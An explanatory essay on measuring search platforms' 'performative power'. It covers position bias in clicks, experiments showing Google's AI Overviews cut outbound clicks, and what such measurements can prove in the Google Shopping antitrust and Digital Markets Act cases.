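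Li and colleagues tested BubbleRank on 100 frequent queries from the Russian search engine Yandex, with clicks simulated by models fitted to real logs. BubbleRank never broke its safety limit. Two faster-learning algorithms, which start by shuffling the whole list, broke it in 57 to 84 of the first 100 searches. BubbleRank lost fewer clicks than these two early on but more over 5 million searches. It was slowest when the best result started in a position that few people looked at, because a result has to win clicks there before it can rise. Few queries are common enough for this kind of learning, so for rare ones a platform has to rely on what it learns from similar queries.

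A platform can also test two complete rankings on separate random groups of users. This comes closest to the definition of performative optimality, because each ranking is judged by the clicks it produces. But the test may favour the existing ranking. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a new model often learns from data shaped by the old one, and that a small test group produces little data of its own. A model that looks slightly worse in the test might therefore do better once everyone uses it.

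### What search companies do with clicks

Companies use clicks to train ranking systems. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke cite work on two-tower models for search at Airbnb and Yandex, and for recommendations at YouTube, which Google owns. Zhang and Bendersky's paper appears on Google's research site, but it doesn't establish what Google Search does. Better evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case over search, where Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in 2023 about Navboost, a ranking system that uses records of past clicks. His testimony confirms that clicks influence Google's order, but Navboost's existence alone doesn't show how well Google separates a result's appeal from its position.

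### Better estimates leave the power in place

Correcting clicks for position gives a platform a more accurate estimate of each result's appeal, but it doesn't reduce the platform's power to direct clicks. On the two-result page, swapping the results changes the click rates by the same amounts whichever order the platform starts from, so the correction leaves performative power unchanged.

Correction can even make that power easier to use. A platform that knows e and r can calculate the clicks each order would produce without trying it. If clicks on A earn more, a platform that shows B first can work out whether putting A first would increase revenue, even though it knows that users prefer B.

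## How much do AI-written answers above the results shift clicks?

A search engine can reduce clicks to websites without reordering its results by answering the question itself. Google has done this since 2024 with AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from web pages. They usually appear above the first result and link to their sources. In an experiment in early 2026, people clicked through to other websites about 40% less often when Google showed them a summary.

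### Hiding the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension that altered Google's page, as Powermeter did. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and followed each for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February. The extension left the AI summaries in place for 396 people. It hid the summaries for another 374 and moved the results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. Unlike Powermeter, this extension also recorded searches that ended without a click, so the rates below are per search.

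The paper's first draft, from April, put the loss of clicks at 38%. The June revision puts it at 39.8%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. When Google wrote a summary, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks on outside websites per search, not counting adverts, compared with 0.62 for people whose extension hid it. The share of searches without such a click was 73% when the summary was shown and 54% when it was hidden. Google wrote a summary for about 41% of searches. On the rest, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often.

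Sen told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the researchers swapped the two groups after two weeks and that hiding the summaries raised clicks again. Clicks on adverts did not change measurably, but they were so rare, at about 0.02 per search in both groups, that the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. In the April draft of *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), hiding a summary at the top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one further down made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Agarwal and Sen had registered this comparison before the experiment. But Google chose where each summary went, and it may put summaries lower down when people are already looking for a particular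 website. Only an experiment that placed the summaries at random could separate the effect of position from the effect of the type of search.

The April draft also gives clicks per search on each ordinary result when the summary was at the top. The last column is calculated from the rounded rates:

| Result | Summary shown | Summary hidden | Share of clicks lost (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | 0.23 | about 0.5 |
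| Second | 0.04 | 0.09 | about 0.6 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.05 | about 0.6 |

The first result lost the most clicks, but in proportion the results below it lost at least as much.

As with the shopping boxes, part of this loss may come from pushing the results down the screen. To isolate the effect of the answer, researchers could fill the same space with text that doesn't answer the question. On searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per search. Hiding it had no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, although these groups were smaller and the estimates less precise. Such a difference would be less expected if displacement alone explained the loss.

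### A lower bound on Google's power

The experiment gives a lower bound on performative power, P, once its four ingredients are fixed:

- The population is the searches for which Google wrote a summary.
- The action is hiding the summary. Google could clearly do this, since its pages had no such summaries before 2024.
- The outcome is the expected number of clicks on outside websites.
- The distance is the absolute difference.

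P is then at least 0.62 − 0.37 = 0.25 clicks per search, before allowing for sampling error. If the outcome is instead whether a search leads to any outside click, P is at least 0.73 − 0.54 = 0.19.

In percentage terms, adding a summary removes 40% of the clicks, and hiding it increases them by 68%.

Averaged over all searches, including those without a summary, the bound falls to about 0.41 × 0.25 = 0.10 clicks per search. The average effect grows as Google shows more summaries. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that summaries appeared on 43% of US searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If each summary had the same effect, the average would have risen from about 0.04 to 0.11 clicks per search.

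In the April draft, people who saw the summaries and stayed for the full two weeks made about 16 clicks to outside sites from searches that showed one. Hiding the summaries added 7.6 clicks per person, with a 95% margin of error of about 4. A cautious investigator would claim that Google can shift at least 3.6 clicks per person over two weeks, about half the central estimate.

Sending people to AI Mode is a more drastic change. In the June revision, people sent there made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google's usual page. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many participants removed the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have liked AI answers more than most people do.

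Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran a second randomised experiment, with 1,100 participants. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) reports that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches with an outside click by 8.8 percentage points. This is close to the 10-point rise across all searches that Agarwal and Sen reported in their April draft from hiding the summaries. In Wang's experiment, restricting people to AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points. It also raised the use of rival search engines by 11.2 points, which suggests that people look elsewhere when a change is large enough for them to dislike it.

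### Lost clicks and redirected clicks

When Powermeter swapped Google's top two results, the first result lost 44% of its recorded clicks. That is close to the 40% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but the figures measure different things. A swap mostly moves clicks from one website to another, while a summary may satisfy users without them clicking anything.

Take the two-result page with A first, and suppose that a summary fully answers 40% of searches and changes nothing in the rest:

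| Page | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, no summary | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B first, no summary | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| A first, with summary | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Page A loses a similar number of clicks from the swap (0.25) and the summary (0.20). But the swap raises total clicks on the results page by 0.05, while the summary lowers them by 0.32.

A log that contains only clicks, like Powermeter's, would not show this loss, because A gets 62.5% of the clicks with or without the summary.

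### Satisfaction and Google's response

Fewer clicks could be good for people if a summary saves them a visit they would have found tedious. After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. Participants with and without the summaries gave ratings of about 4 out of 5, while those sent to AI Mode gave ratings about a point lower.

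The survey could therefore detect a large change for the worse, but it may have missed a small improvement. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google's page or weren't sure. Agarwal told Seufert that people might forget a slight gain in convenience by the end of two weeks. The result is good evidence that most people don't miss the summaries much, but weaker evidence that the summaries save them no time.

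PPC Land reports that Liz Reid, a Google vice president, defended AI Overviews by describing clicks from pages that show them as "higher-quality clicks", with more intent to buy and longer visits. Agarwal and Sen tested a version of this claim in their June revision by measuring how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the site, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups.

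If the summaries mainly removed worthless visits, the remaining visits should have looked better on average. Suppose 100 searches without summaries lead to 62 visits, 20 of them worthless, and the summaries remove 25 visits, including all 20 worthless ones. The worthless share would fall from 32% to zero, a change the researchers would probably have noticed. But their measures are crude, because a person can find an answer in under ten seconds or spend five minutes failing to find one.

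Google also argues that its AI features have kept overall traffic to websites steady, partly by complementing ordinary search. In the April draft, people with summaries made 98 searches on average, about 5 more than people without them, but the margin of error was about 17. The summaries may lead people to search more, but any increase was too small to make up for the lost clicks within two weeks, since total clicks per person also fell. Google's total traffic to websites could still be steady if searching grows over the years for this or other reasons.

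### Comparing searches without an experiment

Researchers at the Pew Research Center had found a similar gap a year earlier by observing people's ordinary searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits.

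Google said the research used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The researchers say they can't establish cause and effect from their data. Google was more likely to write a summary for long queries and for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to visit a website either way. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and grammar of the query and for each person's habits, and the difference in clicks remained. But queries of the same length and form can still differ in how easily a single sentence answers them.

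The researchers also retrieved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after many of the searches. Some people may have seen a summary that was missing in April, or not seen one that was there in April. Such errors, if random, would usually make the two groups look more alike than they were.

Agarwal and Sen's April draft lets us estimate how misleading such a comparison can be. People who saw Google's usual page made 0.38 clicks per search when there was a summary and 0.63 when there wasn't, a gap of 0.25. The true effect of the summaries, measured by random assignment, was 0.24 fewer clicks per search. The simple comparison was nearly right because the searches that triggered summaries led to almost as many clicks as other searches when the summaries were hidden (0.61 each, compared with 0.66). This makes it more plausible that the summaries caused much of Pew's gap too, but they appeared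 on only 18% of searches in Pew's data, and those searches may have been more unusual.

The absolute rates are much lower in Pew's data, partly because Pew counted only the first thing a person did after each visit to a results page.

Effects on individual websites can look different. Khosravi (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages as Google introduced the summaries. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that the estimated loss was about 5% of visits from search, though Google disputes this measure of traffic. A small overall loss is compatible with a large effect per summary. For example, if summaries appear on 15% of searches and remove 40% of the clicks there, the total loss is 6%. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *The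 Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit, which the summaries can cite.

### A newspaper that answers its own readers

An experiment at The Washington Post shows that an AI-written answer can also redirect clicks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in October and early November 2024. Some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI-written answer above the results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's own articles.

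The table shows how the answers changed what readers did immediately after a search:

| Next action | Change in share of searches |
|---|---|
| Open an article from the ordinary results | −21 points |
| Browse elsewhere on the site | −5 points |
| Open an article cited in the answer | +14 points |
| Search again without opening an article | +11 points |

About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often, so the shares describe partly different sets of searches. If the sets were comparable, the shares would mean that the answers changed the next action in at least a quarter of searches. The totals per reader are comparable because the newspaper assigned readers to the two groups at random. Readers with AI answers read 18% less of the newspaper's articles per search but 6% more overall, because they searched more (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06).

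Agarwal and Sen report that on Google, by contrast, links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks. Several differences could explain this. The newspaper's readers had already chosen its website, and every link led to another of its articles. Lee and colleagues also point out that the newspaper benefits from extra searches on its own site, whereas extra searches on Google may benefit Google without bringing publishers more readers.

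### Why websites don't opt out

Since 31 August 2026, a Google setting has let any website keep its pages out of AI Overviews without losing its place in the ordinary results. Google added it after an order from Britain's competition regulator. Liu examined whether websites used the setting, focusing on about 22,000 that seemed most likely to opt out because they already blocked programs from collecting their text for AI.

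Hardly any sites used the setting to leave the summaries. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank but disappeared from the summaries. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with enough data, and the share that went uncited had not risen by mid-November. Liu also tracked the same sites on the same search terms over time and found that those that blocked Google's AI training became 1.1 percentage points more likely to appear as a source, relative to sites that blocked nothing, from a starting rate of 43%.

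That estimate limits the weight of very large sites. Without the limit, the change is −2.6 points, mostly because Google cited Amazon, Reddit and one other large site that blocked its AI training less often than before. Similar sites that did not block the training also lost citations, and Reddit had recovered by November, so a change in how Google picks its sources explains the drop better than an exit by the blocking sites.

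The experiment suggests why a site might not opt out of summaries even if they reduce its traffic. With a summary at the top, the first result gets about 12 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 23 without one. A site that opts out doesn't get those 23 clicks, because Google can still write a summary from other sites' pages. It also gives up any clicks from being cited. One site that opted out estimated that Google's AI features had sent it 21% of its Google clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Liu offers other possible reasons, including that sites are waiting to see what others do, and we can't distinguish between them with this data. Eleven weeks is also a short time for a large publisher to make such a decision.

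### When a language model reads the results

A language model has to read web pages before it can write a summary. If the order of those pages affects what the model recommends, a platform's ranking could influence people who never look at the ranked list.

In Liu's data, sites in Google's top ten appeared among the sources of an AI summary 44% of the time, and sites ranked 11 to 20 appeared less often. This doesn't show that ranking high causes a site to be cited, since a page may rank high and be cited for the same reason, such as answering the question clearly.

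There is little controlled evidence on how the order of documents affects a model's rankings. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, cite earlier research in which document order substantially distorted a model's product rankings, but they don't give the size of the effect. Their own experiment varied the brand name instead of the order. They asked four language models to rank five product pages, and the same page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one, so the models were not judging the product's description alone. Researchers could measure the effect of position in a similar way by giving a model the same five pages in random orders and counting how often it recommends each page from each position.

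## What can performative power prove in a competition case?

A measurement of performative power can help prove that a platform was able to take visitors away from a rival, but it can't prove that doing so broke the law. Both questions arose in the European Commission's case against Google over comparison shopping, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used as the model for their experiment.

### The Google Shopping case

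Comparison shopping services such as Idealo and PriceRunner list what different shops charge for the same product. Idealo is free for users and charges shops for each user who clicks through to their sites, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v Idealo*. Such a business needs a steady supply of visitors, many of whom come from Google, which also runs its own comparison service.

On 27 June 2017, the European Commission announced in *Antitrust* (2017) that it had fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison service. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025), the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in 13 national markets. Google's algorithms demoted rival comparison services in the ordinary results, and Google gave its own service a prominent box with pictures. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average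 on page four of the results, according to the Commission's fact sheet, which Relayto republished.

The Commission objected that Google was using its dominance in general search to gain an advantage in a separate market, because the demotions applied to rivals and not to Google's own service. It did not object to demotions or boxes as such.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the fine in 2021, and the European Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal in *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024). The Court of Justice added that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by favoring its own products over a competitor's, because the circumstances matter. In this case, comparison services depended heavily on visitors from Google, users mostly looked at the first few results, and the services could not effectively replace the visitors that Google diverted.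 Performative power is direct evidence of how users react to position, but much weaker evidence of whether a service can find visitors elsewhere.

### The Commission's evidence

The Commission needed evidence that position affects clicks. According to its 2017 announcement, the top ordinary result received about 35% of all clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two received about 1%. This difference could arise simply because better results rank higher. The Commission therefore also relied on evidence that moving the first result to third place reduced its clicks by about half. In Powermeter's experiment, the same move reduced recorded clicks on Google's first result by 63%.

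The Commission also found that traffic to certain rival sites fell suddenly after Google demoted them, by 85% in the United Kingdom, 92% in Germany and 80% in France, according to the copy of the announcement in BornCity's *EU Antitrust Commission fines Google €2.42 billion*. Some of the sites later recovered part of their traffic, but never all of it. The Commission found that other factors could not explain the drops. The timing makes this persuasive, but the "certain" sites may be the ones that lost most, so the percentages can't be assumed to describe a typical rival.

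The investigation also included an experiment on Bing, which ended after a week. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, citing the General Court's judgment, explain that users had reacted to the drop in result quality. Such a short test can measure only immediate reactions. If the changes are large enough to annoy people, it also mixes the effect of position with the effect of a worse page. Bing's users may also behave differently from Google's.

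One of Google's main complaints in court was that the Commission had not established how much traffic the rivals would have received without the conduct, a comparison known as a counterfactual. Their traffic might have fallen anyway, for example because shoppers had moved to Amazon. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission has to prove a causal link, but allowed it to use a range of evidence and did not require a counterfactual in every case.

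Powermeter's control group answers part of Google's complaint by supplying a counterfactual, but only for immediate clicks in 2023 and 2024. It can't show how many people would have visited a British comparison site in 2010.

### How many visitors could a rival lose?

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their results to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. Suppose a comparison site gets 1,000 visits. Google sends 800 of them, and 560 of those arrive while the site is one of the top two ordinary results. Google then moves the site down one place and adds adverts and a shopping box above it. If this removes 52.8% of the 560 visits, the site loses about 296, or 30% of its total:

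0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

Only one of the four factors comes from the experiment:

| Factor | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the site's visits that come from Google | Suggested by traffic data in the Commission's decision |
| 0.7 | Share of those visits that arrive while the site ranks first or second | Assumed |
| 0.8 | Allowance for a weaker effect in second place | Assumed |
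| 0.66 | Share of its clicks that the first result loses | Measured on searches with a shopping box |

According to the traffic data, up to 82% of visits to comparison services in Europe came from Google. The preprint dates this figure to 2022, which must be a mistake because the decision dates from 2017, so the figure is at least nine years old. "Up to" suggests that 82% is the top of a range, so a typical site may have depended on Google less.

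Since the calculation is a simple product, halving any factor halves the result. The table changes one factor at a time:

| Change | Share of visits lost |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Google supplies 40% of visits, not 80% | 15% |
| Half of Google's visits arrive while the site is in the top two, not 70% | 21% |
| Google adds only the box and moves the site down (0.53 in place of 0.66) | 24% |
| Google only moves the site down (0.44 in place of 0.66) | 20% |
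| The effect is as strong in second place as in first | 37% |

The 24% fits the Commission's case better than the 30% does, because the case concerned the shopping box, and the 0.66 behind the 30% also includes the effect of ordinary adverts. The 0.66 is imprecise too. If each arrangement had about 200 clicks on pages with a shopping box, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.52 to 0.80, and the site's loss would range from 23% to 36%.

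Other choices make the estimate cautious. The researchers apply the allowance for second place to all 560 visits, although some would arrive while the site was first. If the visits were split equally between the two places, the loss would be 33%. They also assume that the site loses none of the Google visits that arrive while it ranks third or lower. Most importantly, they model a drop of one place, while the real demotions often pushed rivals onto later pages.

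The allowance is plausible. In Powermeter's data, the first result lost 44% of its clicks when it moved down one place and the second lost 39%, so the effect was about a tenth weaker for the second. Adverts took clicks mostly from the first result, which is a reason to expect a larger difference between the two results when Google also adds adverts.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the losses on Google are independent of visits from elsewhere. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues state this assumption and leave a more general treatment to later work. The assumption would fail if some people who no longer saw the site on Google typed in its address instead. If a quarter of the 296 lost visitors did that, the site would lose only 222. People who search for a comparison site by name also complicate the calculation, because they will probably find it even in second place and Google may not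 show them a shopping box at all.

The 30% is therefore an illustration of the method. It would become a lower bound on performative power only after an investigator measured all four factors for a particular site. Most of the missing data are easy to obtain in principle, because the site's operator can see where visitors come from and Google has records of where the site ranked when they clicked.

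### Market share, profit margins and clicks

Competition authorities usually start with market share, a company's portion of the sales or use in a defined market. Since 1991, EU courts have treated a share of 50% as evidence of dominance, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Google's share of general search was above 90% in most European countries.

Market share depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the market. Google argued that comparison services compete with shops such as Amazon that host other sellers. Suppose Google's comparison service gets 40 million visits and its direct rivals get 60 million. Google's share is then 40%. If the market also includes a large shopping site with 300 million visits, the share falls to 10%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The effect of moving a rival down Google's page is the same under both definitions.

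The Lerner index measures market power by how far a company can raise its price above its costs:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. A company that charges €10 for something with a marginal cost of €6 has an index of 0.4, while a company with no market power charges only its marginal cost and has an index of 0. People who search on Google pay nothing, so the formula would divide by a price of zero. An economist could apply it to the prices that advertisers pay, but the result would measure Google's power over advertisers, not over the websites in its ordinary results.

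Performative power avoids both problems because it requires neither a price nor a market boundary. It also includes the effects of trust, haste and habit without a theory of how they work, since all three affect the clicks in the experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues regard this as a major advantage over conventional tools, which account for such behaviour poorly.

But an effect per search doesn't measure how many people a platform reaches. In the browser experiment, swapping the top two results reduced the first result's clicks by at least as large a share on Bing as on Google, even though Bing doesn't dominate search. To capture the difference in reach, the investigator must include the share of visits that each search engine supplies. If Bing supplied 5% of the comparison site's visits and the other three factors stayed the same, Bing could redirect about 2% of the site's traffic,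 compared with 30% for Google.

That first factor plays much the same role as a market share. It describes how much one site depends on one supplier of visitors, which is easier to establish than a share of a whole market, but it doesn't account for how the site could respond to losing those visitors. A site that could replace them cheaply by advertising elsewhere would be in a much stronger position than one that could not.

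### Who chooses what to measure?

A determined investigator could get almost any answer, because P depends on the actions and the outcome the investigator chooses. If Google's possible actions include removing the comparison site from its results entirely, the site could lose all 800 of its visits from Google, and P would be at least 0.8. If Google can only move the site down one place, the same calculation gives 0.2.

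Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave the choice to the investigator's judgement, but they based their own on the case. They tested milder versions of the changes that the Commission had objected to, and recorded clicks because the dispute was about traffic. This works well for a case about past conduct. It is weaker when an authority wants to know in advance whether a platform has too much power, because there is no accusation to narrow the list of actions.

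There is also no threshold at which a platform has too much power. The researchers would give the figure to an investigator, who would judge whether the platform's favouring of its own service raises a competition concern. Two investigators could disagree about the same 30%. The consequences also depend on the rival's finances, which a single threshold for P would ignore. If the comparison site earns €100 from its 1,000 visits and has fixed costs of €60, losing 30% of its income reduces its profit from €40 to €10. If the fixed costs are €80, the same loss turns a profit of €20 into a loss of €10.

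Courts took decades to settle on what a given market share implies. Researchers could develop similar benchmarks for performative power by measuring it the same way on many platforms, but the browser experiment covers only two search engines and has very little data for one of them.

### Why power is not the same as harm

The most serious objection is that a search engine could achieve a high P by earning its users' trust. Any useful ranking affects clicks, and a better one may affect them more, because users who can rely on the first result have less reason to look further.

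Hardt and colleagues already separate power from harm. EU competition law similarly allows a company to be dominant and forbids only the abuse of that position. A company may have become dominant because its product is better. The objection therefore rules out treating a high P as illegal or bad in itself, but not using P as evidence about what a platform could do to others.

The charge against Google was unequal treatment, which can't be detected by measuring a rival's lost clicks. Suppose Google moved every comparison service down one place, including its own, because users preferred to go straight to a shop. A rival in second place might lose as many clicks as it would if Google had demoted only its competitors. To tell these two situations apart, an investigator has to compare the rules Google applied to each service.

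Lost clicks also don't show whether users were worse off. Some people may have found a product more quickly in Google's box than on a rival's site, while others may have missed a lower price. Powermeter did not record which websites people visited or what they bought, so its data can't settle this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the fit between their method and existing law as an open question.

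### Damages for the comparison sites

Once the courts upheld the fine, comparison sites could claim damages without proving the original abuse again, as Quartz (2026) reports. They still have to show how much money they lost.

In November 2025, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay €572 million to two German sites, including €465 million to Idealo, according to TechSpot. Idealo had asked for €3.3 billion. Google has appealed. Its general defence, Insurance Journal (2025) reports, is that the advert display it introduced for comparison sites in 2017 has worked well and treats Google's own service and its rivals alike.

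On 1 July 2026, Sweden's Patent and Market Court ordered Google to pay PriceRunner about 14.3 billion kronor in damages, against a claim of about 64 billion before interest (*Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner*, 2026). The award is worth about €1.3 billion, or €1.74 billion with interest, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*. Brick Court Chambers' *Klarna awarded some $2 billion for Google Shopping abuse* (2026) explains that the claim ran to the end of 2023, well past the Commission's decision. The court ruled that Google's 2017 changes did not end the abuse, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 950 million pounds as court finds shopping abuse never stopped*. PYMNTS reports that Google plans to appeal this judgment as well.

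Other claims are still open. In June 2026, Google told a tribunal that it had ended the practices the Commission objected to, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. Mukherjee and Foo report that the British comparison site Kelkoo is seeking billions of pounds and that lawyers are preparing further claims.

Measuring performative power could provide one step of such a calculation. If a demotion reduced a site's traffic from 1,000 visits to 704, restoring its old position would bring back 296 visits, increasing its current traffic by 42%. Multiplying the lost visits by the site's average profit per visit gives a first estimate of its loss. But these claims cover many years, during which a site with more visitors might have become better known, invested more or entered other countries, or might have lost those visitors to Amazon. A court has to decide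 which of these would have happened, and an experiment on immediate clicks can't show that.

### A ban that needs no proof of effects

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead imposes special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. One duty, in force for Google since March 2024, forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

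On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. Besides shopping, the ranking decision covers services for flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, as listed in the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026).

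The Commission did not have to measure how many clicks Google had diverted. PPC Land describes the legal test in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. The Commission had to show that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, that other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and that Google treats its own more favourably. "Similar" refers to what a service does, so the Commission did not have to define a market. Google argued that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm. The Commission replied that it had no duty to investigate effects, and that lower prominence may in itself disadvantage services that users would otherwise have seen more easily.

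This removes much of the need to use performative power to prove a breach. The Commission could not have used the measure in 2017, five years before Hardt and colleagues defined it, and the legal test in 2026 did not require it. Gabriele Carovano, who co-wrote the browser study, works at the Italian Competition Authority, but the paper's opinions do not necessarily reflect the authority's.

Measuring clicks could still help to decide whether Google has complied. The Commission gave Google 60 days to end the breach and let it either give rivals the same prominence as its own services or remove that prominence altogether. Google had already begun testing changes, some of which the Commission called substantial progress. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Google's Kent Walker objects that the company is having to remove features Europeans love,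 such as instant prices for hotels and flights. A group of industry associations welcomed the decision in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but considered the practical details of compliance unresolved. The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the Commission is still discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them.

Visible changes to a page may have little effect on clicks. *Remedies for Self Preferencing* (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, 2026) studied the changes Google made after the 2017 decision and those it made for the DMA in 2024. Both sets of changes clearly altered the layout and labels of the results page, but they had a modest effect on click-through rates in the researchers' simulations.

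An experiment could replace the simulation. Google, or an auditor with a browser extension, could randomly show some users the old page and others the new one, and count visits to rival services per search. To check whether two boxes have equal prominence, the experimenter could randomly swap Google's box with a rival's. If each box gets 12% of clicks when it is on top and 6% when it is below, the two are equally appealing. A page that always puts Google's box on top then gives it twice as many clicks as the rival's because of its position.
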